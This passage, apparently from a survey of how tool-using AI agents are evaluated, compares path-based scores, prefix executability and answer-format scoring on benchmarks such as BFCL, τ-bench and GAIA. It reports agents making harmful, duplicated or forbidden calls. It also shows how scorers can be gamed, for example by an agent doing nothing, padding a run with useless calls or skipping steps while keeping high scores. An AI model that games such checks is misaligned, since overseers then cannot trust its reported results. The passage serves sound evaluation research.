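| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.4 | 4.13 | 0.460 | 0.649 | 0.598 | 0.291 | 68.3% | 76.7% |
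| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.3 | 5.71 | 0.346 | 0.490 | 0.542 | 0.277 | 49.2% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.9 | 0.72 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.405 | 0.258 | 49.3% | 15.9% |

The paper's averages cover only "valid" runs. Dividing each model's total harmful calls by its average per run gives about 92 valid runs for GPT-4o-mini but only 61 for Qwen2.5 7B, so the models were not compared on quite the same tasks.

The results for Qwen2.5 7B are the best evidence for looking at paths. It passes the response check more often than any model except o4-mini, but it makes about twelve calls per run, four of them harmful. But path correctness ranks the eight models in nearly the same order as the state check (rank correlation 0.90), and most of the disagreement comes from Qwen2.5 7B.

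*CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) found the same pattern in a later and larger comparison. It rescored the runs of 11 open models on the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tasks, deducting credit for calls such as unrequested deletions. The leading model lost 14.5 percentage points, but the rank correlation between the new and official scores was 0.98. Path information seems to matter more for deciding whether a model is safe enough to use than for deciding which model is best.

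### The gap with the final state

Michelakis and colleagues draw particular attention to the Legal Compliance world, where all runs pass the state check but path correctness averages only 0.41.

| World | Calls per run | Harmful calls per run | Path correctness | State check | Response check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal Compliance | 5.9 | 3.10 | 0.408 | 100% | 43.6% |
| Web Browsing | 5.6 | 1.23 | 0.452 | 100% | 57.6% |
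| Validation | 6.0 | 1.23 | 0.705 | 100% | 76.7% |
| Communication | 6.2 | 2.25 | 0.726 | 66.7% | 100% |
| Transaction | 6.3 | 1.25 | 0.826 | 75.1% | 82.2% |
| Agentic Farm | 3.8 | 1.83 | 0.425 | 20.0% | 22.0% |
| Agentic Arm | 5.3 | 2.52 | 0.449 | 22.9% | 2.1% |

More than half of the calls in the Legal Compliance runs were harmful, yet the state check passed every run. The world's averages imply about 40 runs, five for each model, presumably including Qwen2.5 0.5B, which usually stops after a call or two. If even its runs all ended in the right state, the tasks probably changed very little that the state check could compare. Web Browsing and Validation, where most tasks only involve reading or testing something, also reach 100%.

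The comparison is also unfair to the leaderboard, because it uses only half of the leaderboard's rule. Kovalenko and Redchych read the program that scores its multi-turn tasks. A turn passes only if the final state matches and the results of all the reference calls appear among the agent's results. In Legal Compliance, at most 43.6% of runs could have passed both of the checks that CORE reports. (This doesn't mean that the combined rule and path correctness agree. A pass rate counts whole runs, while path correctness gives partial credit, so an average of 0.41 could come from a few perfect runs and many poor ones, or from runs that were all mediocre.)

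In the worlds with safety interlocks, where the order of steps matters most, path correctness is instead higher than the pass rate on the state check. On Agentic Farm, 20% of runs pass the state check while path correctness averages 0.425, and Agentic Arm is similar. The paper's own averages contradict its claim that the leaderboard's scores stay high compared with CORE's on the robot farm. Most agents there failed to reach the right state, but path correctness gave them partial credit.

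The farm results are also hard to reconcile with the efficiency formula. Average efficiency there is 0.096, which Michelakis and colleagues attribute partly to long runs, but the farm has the shortest runs of all 15 worlds. The low figure makes more sense if the software gave a zero to agents that stopped before reaching the length of any reference path, in which case it mostly reflects unfinished work rather than wasted calls.

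The composite has a similar problem in the Communication world, where it averages 0.53 although path correctness is 0.726. Michelakis and colleagues attribute this to repeated messages and unstable order. But many of these tasks may need only one message, which leaves no order to assess. Under the published formula, a perfect one-call run gets a composite of 0.75. If the software used an order score of 0, as the terms-of-service example suggests, the same run would get 0.50.

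### When a path score rewards leaving things out

Partial credit can also make a serious omission look minor. In one robotic-arm task, the reference path has six calls: unlock the arm, move it, open the gripper, pick up a box, move again and put the box down. The agent does everything except open the gripper. Its path is one edit away from the reference, so path correctness is 0.833. The five remaining calls are in the right order, which raises the composite to 0.917. Both scores match those in the paper.

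But three of the agent's five calls are harmful, because without an open gripper the automaton has no arrow for picking up the box or for either of the steps after that. Prefix criticality is still 0.938, because the paper uses a β of 0.25 here and the harmful calls come late. With the β of 0.5 from the message example, it would be 0.774. Michelakis and colleagues present these numbers as an improvement over a final-state check that passed the run. The count of three harmful calls is an improvement, but somebody who saw only 0.833, 0.917 and 0.938 would probably think the run had gone well.

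The penalty for an omission also shrinks as tasks get longer. Leaving out one of g steps gives a path correctness of 1 − 1/g, whichever step it is. In a task with twenty steps, an agent that skips the safety unlock scores 0.95, the same as one that forgets a final log entry. A designer who uses CORE for pass/fail decisions can avoid this by passing only runs with a path correctness of exactly 1. Any run that omits a required step then fails, but every permitted order is still accepted.

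An agent can also score better by doing less. Qwen2.5 0.5B makes the fewest harmful calls of the eight models, 0.72 per run, and its path correctness of 0.508 beats that of Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. Michelakis and colleagues recognise that it often stops early, and its response-check score of 15.9%, by far the lowest in the experiment, confirms that it rarely completes the task. But about 38% of the calls it does make are harmful, compared with 33% for the 7B model. The paper defines a harmful-call rate but reports only totals and averages per run, which favour agents that make few calls.

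With harm-local refinement, the 7B model rises to 0.649 and overtakes the smallest one, while the 3B model remains just behind it. The smallest model's score falls slightly, from 0.508 to 0.497. That shouldn't happen if refinement only adds reference paths, since adding paths can't make the best match worse.

The extreme case is a test agent that takes no action. By the published definitions, it gets a harmful-call rate of 0 and a prefix criticality of 1, the best possible results on both safety measures. Its path correctness is 0, but its composite score is still 0.25. State checks have the same problem, because they pass an inactive agent when the task requires no changes. This may help explain why Qwen2.5 0.5B passed the state check in 49.3% of its runs. Michelakis and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting the five measures side by side instead of combining them. This is essential for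 the safety measures, which mean little unless the agent also finished the task.

### How much harm leaves no trace?

CORE's argument about reversed transfers is sound, but it doesn't establish how often agents do such things. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) provides some evidence from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps backed by databases. Its agents write blocks of code that make several calls. If a block fails halfway, some of its changes have already taken effect, and an agent that reruns the whole block may repeat them.

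Trofimov and Novikov sampled 200 such episodes from recorded runs. They replayed each one and compared the database before the failed block, after it and at the end of the run. The failed block had demonstrably changed the database in 145 episodes, and they could determine the outcome in 143. In 30 of these, the agent did something harmful while recovering. After correcting for how they drew the sample, they estimate a rate of 24.6%, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%.

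| Model | Episodes | Harmful recoveries | Of these, duplicated actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 24 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 6 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77 | 11 | 4 |
| Others | 10 | 2 | 1 |

Newer models have replaced most of these, and only nine of the 200 episodes came from models released in 2026.

Duplicated actions were thus common, but in all 30 cases the damage was still there when the run ended. If we also count episodes where the database didn't confirm a partial change, agents repaired the harm in only 2 of 51. This suggests that agents rarely reverse their mistakes completely, at least in the shopping app that supplied nearly all the confirmed episodes.

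A state check can still miss a lasting change to the database if it doesn't compare the right records. Trofimov and Novikov cite an earlier study, *Rubicon*, which found that the scorer of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, accepted a duplicated refund. The state check in the kettle example would catch this because it requires exactly one new row. A better state check may be enough for this sort of repetition, and it would take much less work than an automaton.

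However, some actions leave the compared state unchanged. Kovalenko and Redchych point out that an agent can delete a file and recreate it without lowering its score on the Berkeley leaderboard. A path rule has a clear advantage in such cases, and also when an agent skips a required read.

Checking for repeated calls would not replace the automaton. Trofimov and Novikov tried a rule that flags an agent for calling the same tool again after a failure. It found 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all harm, because the rest was largely deletions and wrong actions the agent took for the first time, such as ordering the wrong product. An automaton for the task would have no arrow for such an order.

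### The work of writing automata

The main obstacle to using CORE is that each prompt needs its own automaton, which somebody has to verify by hand. That is manageable for a research paper with about 92 tasks, the number the tables imply. Kim and colleagues designed TRACE to avoid this work on large benchmarks.

Automata save some writing because one diagram can represent many paths. Five independent steps have 120 possible orders but need only 32 states, one for each combination of finished steps. The number of states still doubles with each additional independent step. If the designer overlooks a valid approach and leaves out its arrows, CORE records an agent that uses it as having made harmful calls.

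One way to reduce the work is to generate the valid orders with a program, as Yu and colleagues do. Their program accounts only for which tools need output from other tools, so it would miss an identity check that the policy requires but the refund tool doesn't, unless somebody added that dependency.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds state machines automatically from recorded runs, within milliseconds. These machines are useful for predicting an agent's next step or spotting a run that is likely to fail. But they describe what agents have done, which can differ from what they are permitted to do. If agents in the recorded runs regularly skipped the identity check, the machine would contain a path without it.

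Kovalenko and Redchych describe the tools once instead of every task. They ran each of the leaderboard's 128 functions in its simulator and compared the state before and after. They found that 79 functions only read the state and 49 change it. Two people and two language models then labeled which changes were destructive, meaning that they delete data, move money, reach other people or act on the physical world. All four agreed on 38 of the 49. The disagreements included whether overwriting a file counts as deleting it and whether filing a support ticket reaches another person. Kovalenko and Redchych settled these by treating a function as destructive if any of the four had labeled it that way, which gave 24 destructive functions.

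Their scorer can then count destructive or duplicated calls in any recorded run. It still needs a reference path to decide which destructive calls the user wanted, but it doesn't need a complete diagram of what is permitted. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses no reference path and checks only whether each call could run.

Michelakis and colleagues acknowledge that automata may not scale to complicated environments. A diagram of separate calls can't easily represent continuous movement, timing within a call or the quality of a user's experience. In an environment with random events, evaluators would also need to run the same agent several times to get a distribution of scores. They claim that the five measures together detect every failure in an agent's sequence of calls, but only as the automaton defines failure, so the measures don't reveal a missing rule or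 an incorrect arrow. As with other path rules, they also miss a mistake in the agent's final text unless the designer adds an action for it.

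## Prefix executability: asking whether each call could run

CORE requires someone to write down what each task permits. Rezaeian and colleagues avoid that work by testing only whether each call could run when the agent made it. The tool definitions and the environment are enough to decide this, so one program can score every task in a benchmark without a reference path, an automaton or an LLM judge.

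A prefix is the beginning of a path, such as its first call or its first three calls. It is executable if every call in it could run.

### How the replay works

The program starts from the task's initial state and goes through the agent's calls in order. For each call, it checks that:

1. the tool is available to the agent at that point;
2. the arguments fit the tool's schema;
3. any value the call refers to, such as an order number from an earlier result, exists, is up to date and has the right type;
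4. the agent has already obtained any information it needs from the user or a lookup;
5. the state meets the call's preconditions (an order must exist before the agent can refund it).

If the call meets these conditions and the environment accepts it, the program updates the state and checks the next call. At the first failure, it records the position and a single cause, then stops checking. The benchmark's own rule determines final success from the whole run, so an agent can make an impossible call and still pass the task.

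If an agent makes no calls, the program treats the run as one failed call, unless the task can be completed without tools. This closes a gap in CORE, where an inactive agent gets the best possible result on both safety measures.

### The measures on five refund runs

The first-error depth (FED) is the position of the first call that could not run. If all n calls could run, FED is n + 1.

Three of the runs below come from the refund example, and runs E and F are new. In run E, the agent mistypes the order number, gets an error and corrects it. In run F, it tries to look up the order using the customer number, gets an error, checks the customer's identity and gives up. A run succeeds here if it passes both the state check and the value test.

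| Run | Calls | n | FED | (FED − 1)/n | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | identity check, order lookup, refund | 3 | 4 | 1 | yes |
| B | order lookup, refund | 2 | 3 | 1 | yes |
| C | identity check, order lookup | 2 | 3 | 1 | no |
| E | identity check, order lookup, failed refund, refund | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | yes |
| F | failed order lookup, identity check | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |

The other measures summarize a set of runs:

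| Measure | Definition | Value for the five runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executability curve at depth k | share of all runs with FED greater than k | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0 for k = 1 to 4 |
| Fully executable share | share of runs with FED = n + 1 | 0.6 |
| Normalised area | average of (FED − 1)/n | 0.7 |
| Recovery rate | share of runs with a failed call that still succeed | 0.5 |

The curve falls from 0.8 to 0.2 at the third call, but only run E failed there. Runs B and C had already ended. Rezaeian and colleagues therefore also calculate the share among runs long enough to include a given call. Two runs made at least three calls, and one of them was still executable at the third, so this share is 0.5.

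The normalised area gives partial credit for a late first error and is never lower than the fully executable share. The average FED is harder to interpret because it depends on length. Runs B and E both have a FED of 3, although only run E has a failed call.

### Splitting success into clean and recovered runs

Let q be the fully executable share, s the success rate among fully executable runs, and r the recovery rate. Every run either contains a failed call or doesn't, so the probability of success is the sum of two parts:

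P(success) = P(success without a failed call) + P(success after a failed call)

P(success) = qs + (1 − q)r

In the refund example, q is 0.6, s is 2/3 and r is 0.5. Clean runs contribute 0.4 and recovered runs 0.2, for a total of 0.6.

In the formula, if s and r stay fixed, raising q by one percentage point changes the success rate by s − r points. Making more runs executable therefore raises the success rate only if clean runs succeed more often than runs with a failed call.

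### Four agents on three benchmarks

Rezaeian and colleagues used 200 multi-turn tasks from version 3 of the Berkeley leaderboard (BFCL), 200 from ToolSandbox, and all 164 airline and retail tasks in the main split of τ³-bench, a later version of τ-bench. They ran each of the 564 tasks once with every combination of three models (GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick) and four agents, for a total of 6,768 runs. Newer models have since replaced these three, and *TwinCheck* (Dai and Huang, 2026) was already testing GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026.

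The four agents differ in how they plan:

- The agent without a plan alternates between written reasoning and tool calls, a method called ReAct.
- With an optional plan, a model first writes a plan, but nothing makes the agent follow it.
- With an unchecked plan, the agent receives the plan as an instruction to follow.
- With a checked plan, an LLM verifier first looks for missing tools, bad arguments, unmet preconditions and values that won't exist yet. If it finds a fault, the planner revises the plan, with a limit of five versions on BFCL and ToolSandbox.

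The table shows the results for GPT-5.4. The paper doesn't print s, but it follows from the other figures to within about 0.01.

| Benchmark | Plan | Fully executable (q) | Success if fully executable (s) | Recovered after a failed call | Final success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BFCL | none | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0 of 61 | 0.61 |
| BFCL | optional | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0 of 44 | 0.78 |
| BFCL | unchecked | 0.47 | 1.00 | 93 of 106 | 0.94 |
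| BFCL | checked | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0 of 12 | 0.94 |
| ToolSandbox | none | 0.74 | 0.70 | 14 of 52 | 0.59 |
| ToolSandbox | optional | 0.82 | 0.70 | 6 of 35 | 0.61 |
| ToolSandbox | unchecked | 0.48 | 0.65 | 75 of 103 | 0.69 |
| ToolSandbox | checked | 0.94 | 0.66 | 2 of 13 | 0.63 |
| τ³-bench | none | 0.95 | 0.44 | 2 of 9 | 0.43 |
| τ³-bench | optional | 0.94 | 0.48 | 1 of 10 | 0.46 |
| τ³-bench | unchecked | 0.93 | 0.53 | 3 of 12 | 0.51 |
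| τ³-bench | checked | 0.93 | 0.47 | 3 of 11 | 0.46 |

On BFCL, the agent with an unchecked plan tied for first on success but came last on executability. About half of its successes followed a failed call. Checking the plan doubled the fully executable share, from 0.47 (95% interval 0.40 to 0.54) to 0.94 (0.91 to 0.97). Final success did not change, so a company that looked only at success would have no reason to prefer either agent.

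The contrast is even greater with Llama 4 Maverick. Only 10 of its 200 unchecked-plan runs on BFCL were fully executable. All 10 succeeded, but so did 138 of the other 190, so 93% of the successes came after a failed call. Checking the plan raised the fully executable share from 0.05 to 0.88 and the success rate from 0.74 to 0.79.

On ToolSandbox, GPT-5.4 with an unchecked plan succeeded slightly more often in runs with a failed call (0.73) than in runs without one (0.65), so a failed call did not indicate a bad result for this agent. One possible reason is that an agent can use an error message to work out what to fix. The unchecked plan also had the highest success rate, although its interval (0.62 to 0.76) overlaps that of the checked plan (0.56 to 0.69).

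### Two puzzles in the BFCL results

With GPT-5.4, three of the four agents never recovered from a failed call on BFCL, while the fourth recovered 88% of the time. The benchmark gives an agent credit if it repairs a mistake before the user's next message (*Switchcraft*, 2026). The agent without a plan sees each call's result and can try again, so 0 recoveries in 61 runs is surprising.

The failed calls may be of different kinds. In 50 of the 200 sampled tasks, BFCL withholds a function that the agent needs and supplies it on the next turn. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) points out that what the agent does while the function is missing affects the verdict only through the state it leaves behind. An agent with a fixed plan might call the missing function, get an error, and then call it successfully a turn later. But these 50 tasks can't account for all 106 runs with a failed call. The cause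 matters because, by the same measure, a failed call looks fatal for three agents and almost harmless for the fourth.

The success rates are also high. Dai and Huang tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, on 159 tasks from the same four categories in BFCL's next version, and it succeeded on 45.3% of them. That is well below the 61% that GPT-5.4 reached without a plan, though the samples and set-ups differ. The 94% figure is more useful for comparing the agents in this experiment than for estimating how well GPT-5.4 handles such tasks in general.

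### Does checking the plan help elsewhere?

The improvement in executability did not carry over to τ³-bench. With GPT-5.4, nearly every run was already fully executable, and the checked plan made no visible difference. The rankings by success and executability differed there too, but the agent without a plan led on executability by only one run out of 164. With Llama 4 Maverick, the agent with the checked plan had the lowest share of fully executable runs of the four agents, at 0.51.

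Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that user replies and changes in the environment can make an advance plan outdated. That seems plausible, though they didn't test it.

A closer test of the verifier on τ³-bench gave each version of the agent the same initial plan. A GPT-5.4 verifier with up to five attempts changed the fully executable share by 0.006, with an interval from −0.018 to 0.030, and added 40,700 tokens and 177 seconds per run. In the main experiment, the agent with a checked plan used only about 3,000 more tokens and 15 more seconds than the one with an unchecked plan, so the extra tokens and time vary a lot with the set-up.

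In another version, a program told the agent that its plan had been accepted, although nothing had checked it. Final success fell by 0.073 (interval −0.140 to −0.012). Approval alone can therefore change how an agent behaves, and some of the effect on BFCL may come from approval or from the extra computation. The verifier's checklist also closely matches the faults that the replay counts, so an effective verifier should improve the fully executable share.

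Some checks don't need a language model. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that inspects each action of a coding agent just before it runs, for example by checking whether a file exists. It takes a median of 1.5 milliseconds and uses no tokens. On 79 tasks where agents had previously made impossible calls, it cut running time by 15.8% and token use by 11.8% without reducing the number of tasks solved. Because the program checks the current state, it also avoids the problem of an outdated plan.

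### Calls that run but shouldn't

The τ³-bench results also show that runs often fail even when every call can run. Without a plan, GPT-5.4 made no failed calls in 155 of its 164 runs, but only about 69 of those 155 succeeded. More than half of all its runs therefore failed the benchmark without a failed call.

Researchers noticed this difference before tool-using agents were common. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) asked language models to write plans for household tasks in a simulator. The simulator could execute 39% of the plans from the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, but human judges considered only 29% of that model's plans correct. For the much larger GPT-3, 8% of plans were executable and 78% were judged correct. Smaller models often repeated the example from the prompt, which was executable but belonged to a different task. They also wrote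 shorter plans, which had fewer steps that could fail. Both models are obsolete, but short runs have the same advantage in prefix executability. For example, a run that looks up order 4417 once and then stops is fully executable.

Useless calls can even raise the normalised area. Run E scores 0.5 because its third call of four fails. If the agent first looked up the order ten more times, the failure would come at call 13 of 14 and the run would score 0.86. Kovalenko and Redchych measured such waste on BFCL, where steps beyond the reference path consumed between 2% and 28% of the input tokens used by 11 open models.

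Other executable calls undo useful work. Dai and Huang built a program that looks for calls reversing an earlier successful step when the user hasn't asked for it. Removing or replacing suspect calls raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success on the 159 BFCL tasks from 45.3% to 58.5%. Across these and a second set of tasks, the program turned 37 failed runs into successes, and in each it had removed a vehicle-control call that undid an earlier step. A replay would normally accept such a call because the vehicle can carry it out, but BFCL's state check detected the resulting error.

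Executability also misses forbidden calls, which is a more serious gap for the refund shop. Run B is fully executable because the refund tool doesn't require an identity check. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes airline tasks in which the software likewise enforces only some of the rules. It rejects a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but it doesn't enforce the policy's baggage allowance, so the agent decides how many bags to charge for.

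A designer can close part of this gap by adding the policy to the preconditions. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) used 45 rules covering 43 tools to do this for customer-service tasks. When they applied the rules to unguarded runs by five Qwen models, they found at least 33 forbidden calls that had run and changed the state. With a similar rule in the refund shop, run B would fail at the refund.

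Preconditions would not catch every wrong argument. If the agent refunds order 4471 instead of 4417, and both orders belong to the same verified customer, the call can run. If it enters 44170 and no such order exists, the call fails. Prefix executability gives the first run full marks and penalizes the second, even though the first mistake refunds the wrong order and the second only returns an error.

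### Failed calls that do no harm

Rezaeian and colleagues give an example of a harmless failure. An agent tries to remove a contact by phone number, but the tool needs an internal identifier, so it rejects the call and changes nothing. The agent then searches for the contact, gets the identifier and removes the right person. The user has what she asked for, but the run has a FED of 1 and a normalised area of 0, and it doesn't count as fully executable. Because the replay stops at the first failure, an agent that repeated the bad call twenty times would get the same scores.

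*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a less severe scheme. Human experts labeled each step of 1,000 runs as helpful, neutral or harmful. A reasonable attempt that achieves little can be neutral, and correcting an earlier mistake counts as helpful. After an error, the steps that depend on it also count as harmful, but only until the agent corrects it. The search in the contact example would therefore earn credit. The scheme is laborious because two experts had to label each of the 8,509 steps. They agreed on 89.1% of them.

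Shan and colleagues examined 4,398 runs by the coding agent SWE-agent and found at least one impossible call in 32.3% of the successful runs and 46.6% of the failed ones. A rule that accepted only fully executable runs would therefore have rejected nearly a third of the successful ones. Even harmless failures take time, however. When agents recovered from a failed command, recovery took a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens.

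## Answers that must arrive in a required form

Output-format scoring uses only the agent's final text, which the path scores described so far ignore. It suits tasks that end in a short answer, such as a number or a name, because a program can compare that answer with the right one almost instantly. But the same answer can take many forms, so the program needs a rule for which ones to accept.

### From instruction to verdict

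Scoring a value in a set form takes four steps:

1. Instruct: the task description explains where to put the answer and how to write it.
2. Extract: a program finds the answer in the final text, for example by searching for a fixed phrase or reading a JSON field.
3. Normalise: the program removes differences that shouldn't matter, such as capital letters or extra spaces.
4. Compare: the program checks the result against the expected answer, or key.

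A good run can fail at any of these steps. In the refund example, the agent should report 38.50 in a JSON field called `refund_amount`. If it names the field `refundAmount`, the program finds nothing to extract. If it writes the amount as "38,50", with the decimal comma used in much of Europe, a program that deletes commas reads it as 3850. If the task description never asked for JSON, the agent could not have known what format the program required.

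Benchmarks handle these steps differently. *Profile-Then-Reason* (2026) treats 18.0 and 18 as equal in arithmetic problems and compares answers to trivia questions with a list of accepted names. *OmniGAIA* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with several kinds of media, requires agents to put their answer between an opening and a closing tag. When an exact match isn't enough, an LLM judge compares the answer key with the last 20 words of the agent's answer.

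### GAIA's final-answer rule

Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) wrote the 466 questions in *GAIA* for assistants that can browse the web, read files and run code. They published the answers to 166 and withheld the other 300 for a public leaderboard. Each question has one short correct answer. The benchmark doesn't score how an assistant reaches it, because one assistant might remember a fact that another has to look up.

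The prompt instructs the agent to report its thoughts and end with "FINAL ANSWER:" followed by the answer. Unless the question specifies otherwise, numbers should have no thousands commas or units, and names should have no articles or abbreviations. Lists should have commas between items.

Hugging Face, which hosts the leaderboard, publishes the scoring program. It chooses one of three comparisons according to the key:

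- If the key is a number, the program deletes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the agent's answer. The two numbers must then be exactly equal.
- If the key contains a comma or semicolon, the program splits both answers at those marks. They must have the same number of items, in the same order, and each pair must match.
- For any other key, the program removes spaces, punctuation and capital letters from both answers, which must then be identical.

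The table shows the verdicts that follow from this code. The first three keys come from sample questions in the paper, and the last two are invented.

| Key | Agent's answer | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 90.0 | pass | same number |
| 90 | 90 participants | fail | the program can't read it as a number |
| +4.6 | 4.6% | pass | the program deletes the percent sign, and the plus sign makes no difference |
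| White; 5876 | White; 5,876 | fail | the extra comma produces three items instead of two |
| Louvre | the Louvre | fail | the program doesn't remove articles |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | fail | the program compares "12" with "05" |
| 1/2 | 12 | false pass | the program deletes the slash |

One question asks which member of a group of astronauts spent the least time in space, and for how many minutes. It tells the agent to separate the name from the number with a semicolon and to use commas as thousands separators, so "White; 5,876" should pass. But the key printed in the paper has no comma, so an agent that follows the instructions fails, while one that also leaves out the comma passes.

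In other cases the scorer is more lenient than the instructions. For instance, it ignores a dollar sign, which the prompt normally forbids. It also ignores punctuation in a single answer but keeps it in a list, so "St. Petersburg" matches "St Petersburg" as a single answer but not as a list item.

The published scorer doesn't extract the answer from the agent's output, so whoever runs the agent has to do that first. If they submit the whole line "FINAL ANSWER: 90", the scorer can't parse it as a number and marks a correct answer wrong.

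Researchers also describe and apply the rule in different ways. *Memento* (2025), a paper on an agent tested on GAIA, describes a normalisation that removes articles. The software package OpenJarvis has a version of the scorer that adds an LLM judge as a fallback. Either method could accept "the Louvre", which the official program rejects.

This makes small differences between published GAIA scores hard to interpret, but the overall improvement is much too large for such details to explain. In 2023, GPT-4 with plugins answered 15% of the questions correctly, compared with 92% for people. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported 64.8% on the public questions for an agent running Claude Opus 4. *Memento* reported 87.9% for its agent, which used GPT-4.1 and o3 and had three attempts at each question. Newer models have since replaced all of these models.

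### Tests of form alone

A program can check an answer's form without an answer key. Besides checking for JSON, it can check whether an answer has fewer than fifty words or exactly three bullet points. Such tests are a reasonable way to measure whether a model follows formatting instructions, but an answer with the wrong refund amount can still pass.

Tests of an answer's form can also be trivial to pass. XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage* documents software that makes a model's output fit a JSON schema by restricting what the model can write at each point. With this software, even a very weak model can produce the right fields with the right types, so a perfect score on a JSON test may reflect the software more than the model.

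### When another program reads the output

The form of an answer matters when a program has to use it, as with the shop's bookkeeping program. A benchmark for such a job should fail an answer in the wrong form, but reporting form and value separately helps. A single pass/fail score gives zero both to an agent that writes the wrong amount in correctly formatted JSON and to one that writes the right amount in prose, although the two need different fixes.

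Tool calls have the same requirement, because the application must read a call before running it. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* can test this in two ways, as *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) explains. In prompt mode, the model receives the tool descriptions as ordinary text and writes its call as text for a program to parse. In native mode, the software that runs the model handles the notation and passes the call through dedicated fields.

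A model that picks the right function and arguments can therefore fail in prompt mode because of a misplaced bracket. When a model supported both modes, the EngGPT2 comparison tested it in both and reported the better result. This is a fair way to estimate what each model can do, but a company whose application supports only one mode would need the result for that mode.

Researchers can measure how much the notation affects the score by changing it while keeping the tasks the same. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a guide to running the leaderboard's fourth version, lists format sensitivity among the abilities that version tests. The leaderboard reports this result but doesn't count it towards the total score.

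*Notation Matters* (2026) applies the same idea to about 2,040 BFCL tasks by changing the notation of the tool descriptions and the calls. Its program parses the model's entire reply strictly, so a polite sentence before a correct call would presumably cause parsing to fail. In multi-turn tasks, only the notation of the input changes, because BFCL's own program accepts calls only in Python notation. Those tasks therefore can't show whether a model would do better with a different notation for its calls.

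### How often extraction fails

Detailed figures on extraction failures come from question answering without tools. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, gave 15 sets of questions to 36 open models and told them to finish with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. A program searched for that pattern to extract the answers, then compared them with the answer key. A separate language model labelled every answer as right or wrong, and its labels agreed with 97.5% of 3,212 human judgments.

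The table shows how many percentage points lower each model's accuracy was when scored by the program than when scored by those labels. Passage questions ask for information from a text supplied with the question.

| Model | Multiple choice: extraction | Multiple choice: comparison | Passage: extraction | Passage: comparison | Maths: extraction | Maths: comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
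| Llama 3 8B | −0.9 | −22.3 | −4.0 | −17.0 | −0.8 | −4.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | −1.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −18.3 | −29.0 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.1 | +0.2 | 0.0 | −28.7 | −1.1 | −9.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.5 | −2.7 | 0.0 | −20.2 | −5.3 | −6.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.5 | −23.3 | 0.0 | −25.1 | −2.6 | −7.7 |

Newer models have since replaced these. Larger models generally followed the format better, but the program failed to extract an answer from more than 60% of Llama 3 70B's maths replies, which lowered the model's accuracy by 29 points.

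Some unreadable answers are also wrong. Llama 3 70B's figures imply that fewer than half of its unreadable maths answers were right. About 20% of Qwen3 32B's maths answers were unreadable, but this lowered its score by only 2.6 points, so only about one in eight of them was right. This is possibly because the experiment limited replies to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text), so a model that got lost in a long calculation may never have reached its final line.

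Outside maths, most of the loss in score occurred after extraction. Gemma 3 27B followed the format almost perfectly on passage questions but still lost 28.7 points, because it tended to put the right phrase inside a longer answer. The comparison measured overlap with the answer key's wording, so the extra words lowered its score.

Better extraction would therefore not help much with these questions. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small language model to judge answers, and first used it only where extraction had failed. The share of correct verdicts on passage questions rose from 73.0% to 75.2%. When the small model judged every answer, the share rose to 89.2%. (It had learned from labels by the same model that supplied the labels for the test, which gave it an advantage.)

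These errors also change which model looks best. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3 32B fell by nearly 18 places among the 36 models, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B rose by about six.

Agents with tools show signs of a similar effect. In *EFFGEN*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026) built an agent framework for small models and tested it on the MATH-500 set of maths problems. With the framework, the score of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rose from 28.6% to 36.0%. They attribute the gains on this test to better handling of instructions and formats, not better mathematics. The score alone would not show which of these had improved. Newer models have replaced this one too.

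### Fractions marked wrong against percentages

A correct value can also fail because the answer key uses another unit. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) audited a benchmark in which agents copy data from several sources into a warehouse and calculate new tables from it. A program compares each column of those tables with a key. This is a state check, because the agent's final text isn't scored, but the program must still determine whether two ways of writing a value mean the same thing.

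One column had the description "The GNP growth rate of the country." For Aruba, the agent entered 0.0441, while the answer key had 4.41. All 178 non-empty values in the column differed from the key by exactly a factor of 100, and the program rejected every one. Zanoli and colleagues call this an "evaluation false positive" because the program reported an error where there was none.

They argue that "rate" normally means a fraction, so the agent's answer fit the description better than the answer key did. That seems a little generous, since people usually quote economic growth as a percentage. A dashboard that adds a percent sign to the stored number would show growth of 0.0441% for Aruba. The main fault is that the description didn't name the unit. GAIA's butterfat question avoids this by asking "how many percent" and specifying one decimal place.

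The audit covered runs by SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. The program had rejected 660 columns in 81 failed tasks:

| Cause of the rejection | Columns | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's mistake | 442 | 67.0% |
| Correct column rejected by the program | 156 | 23.6% |
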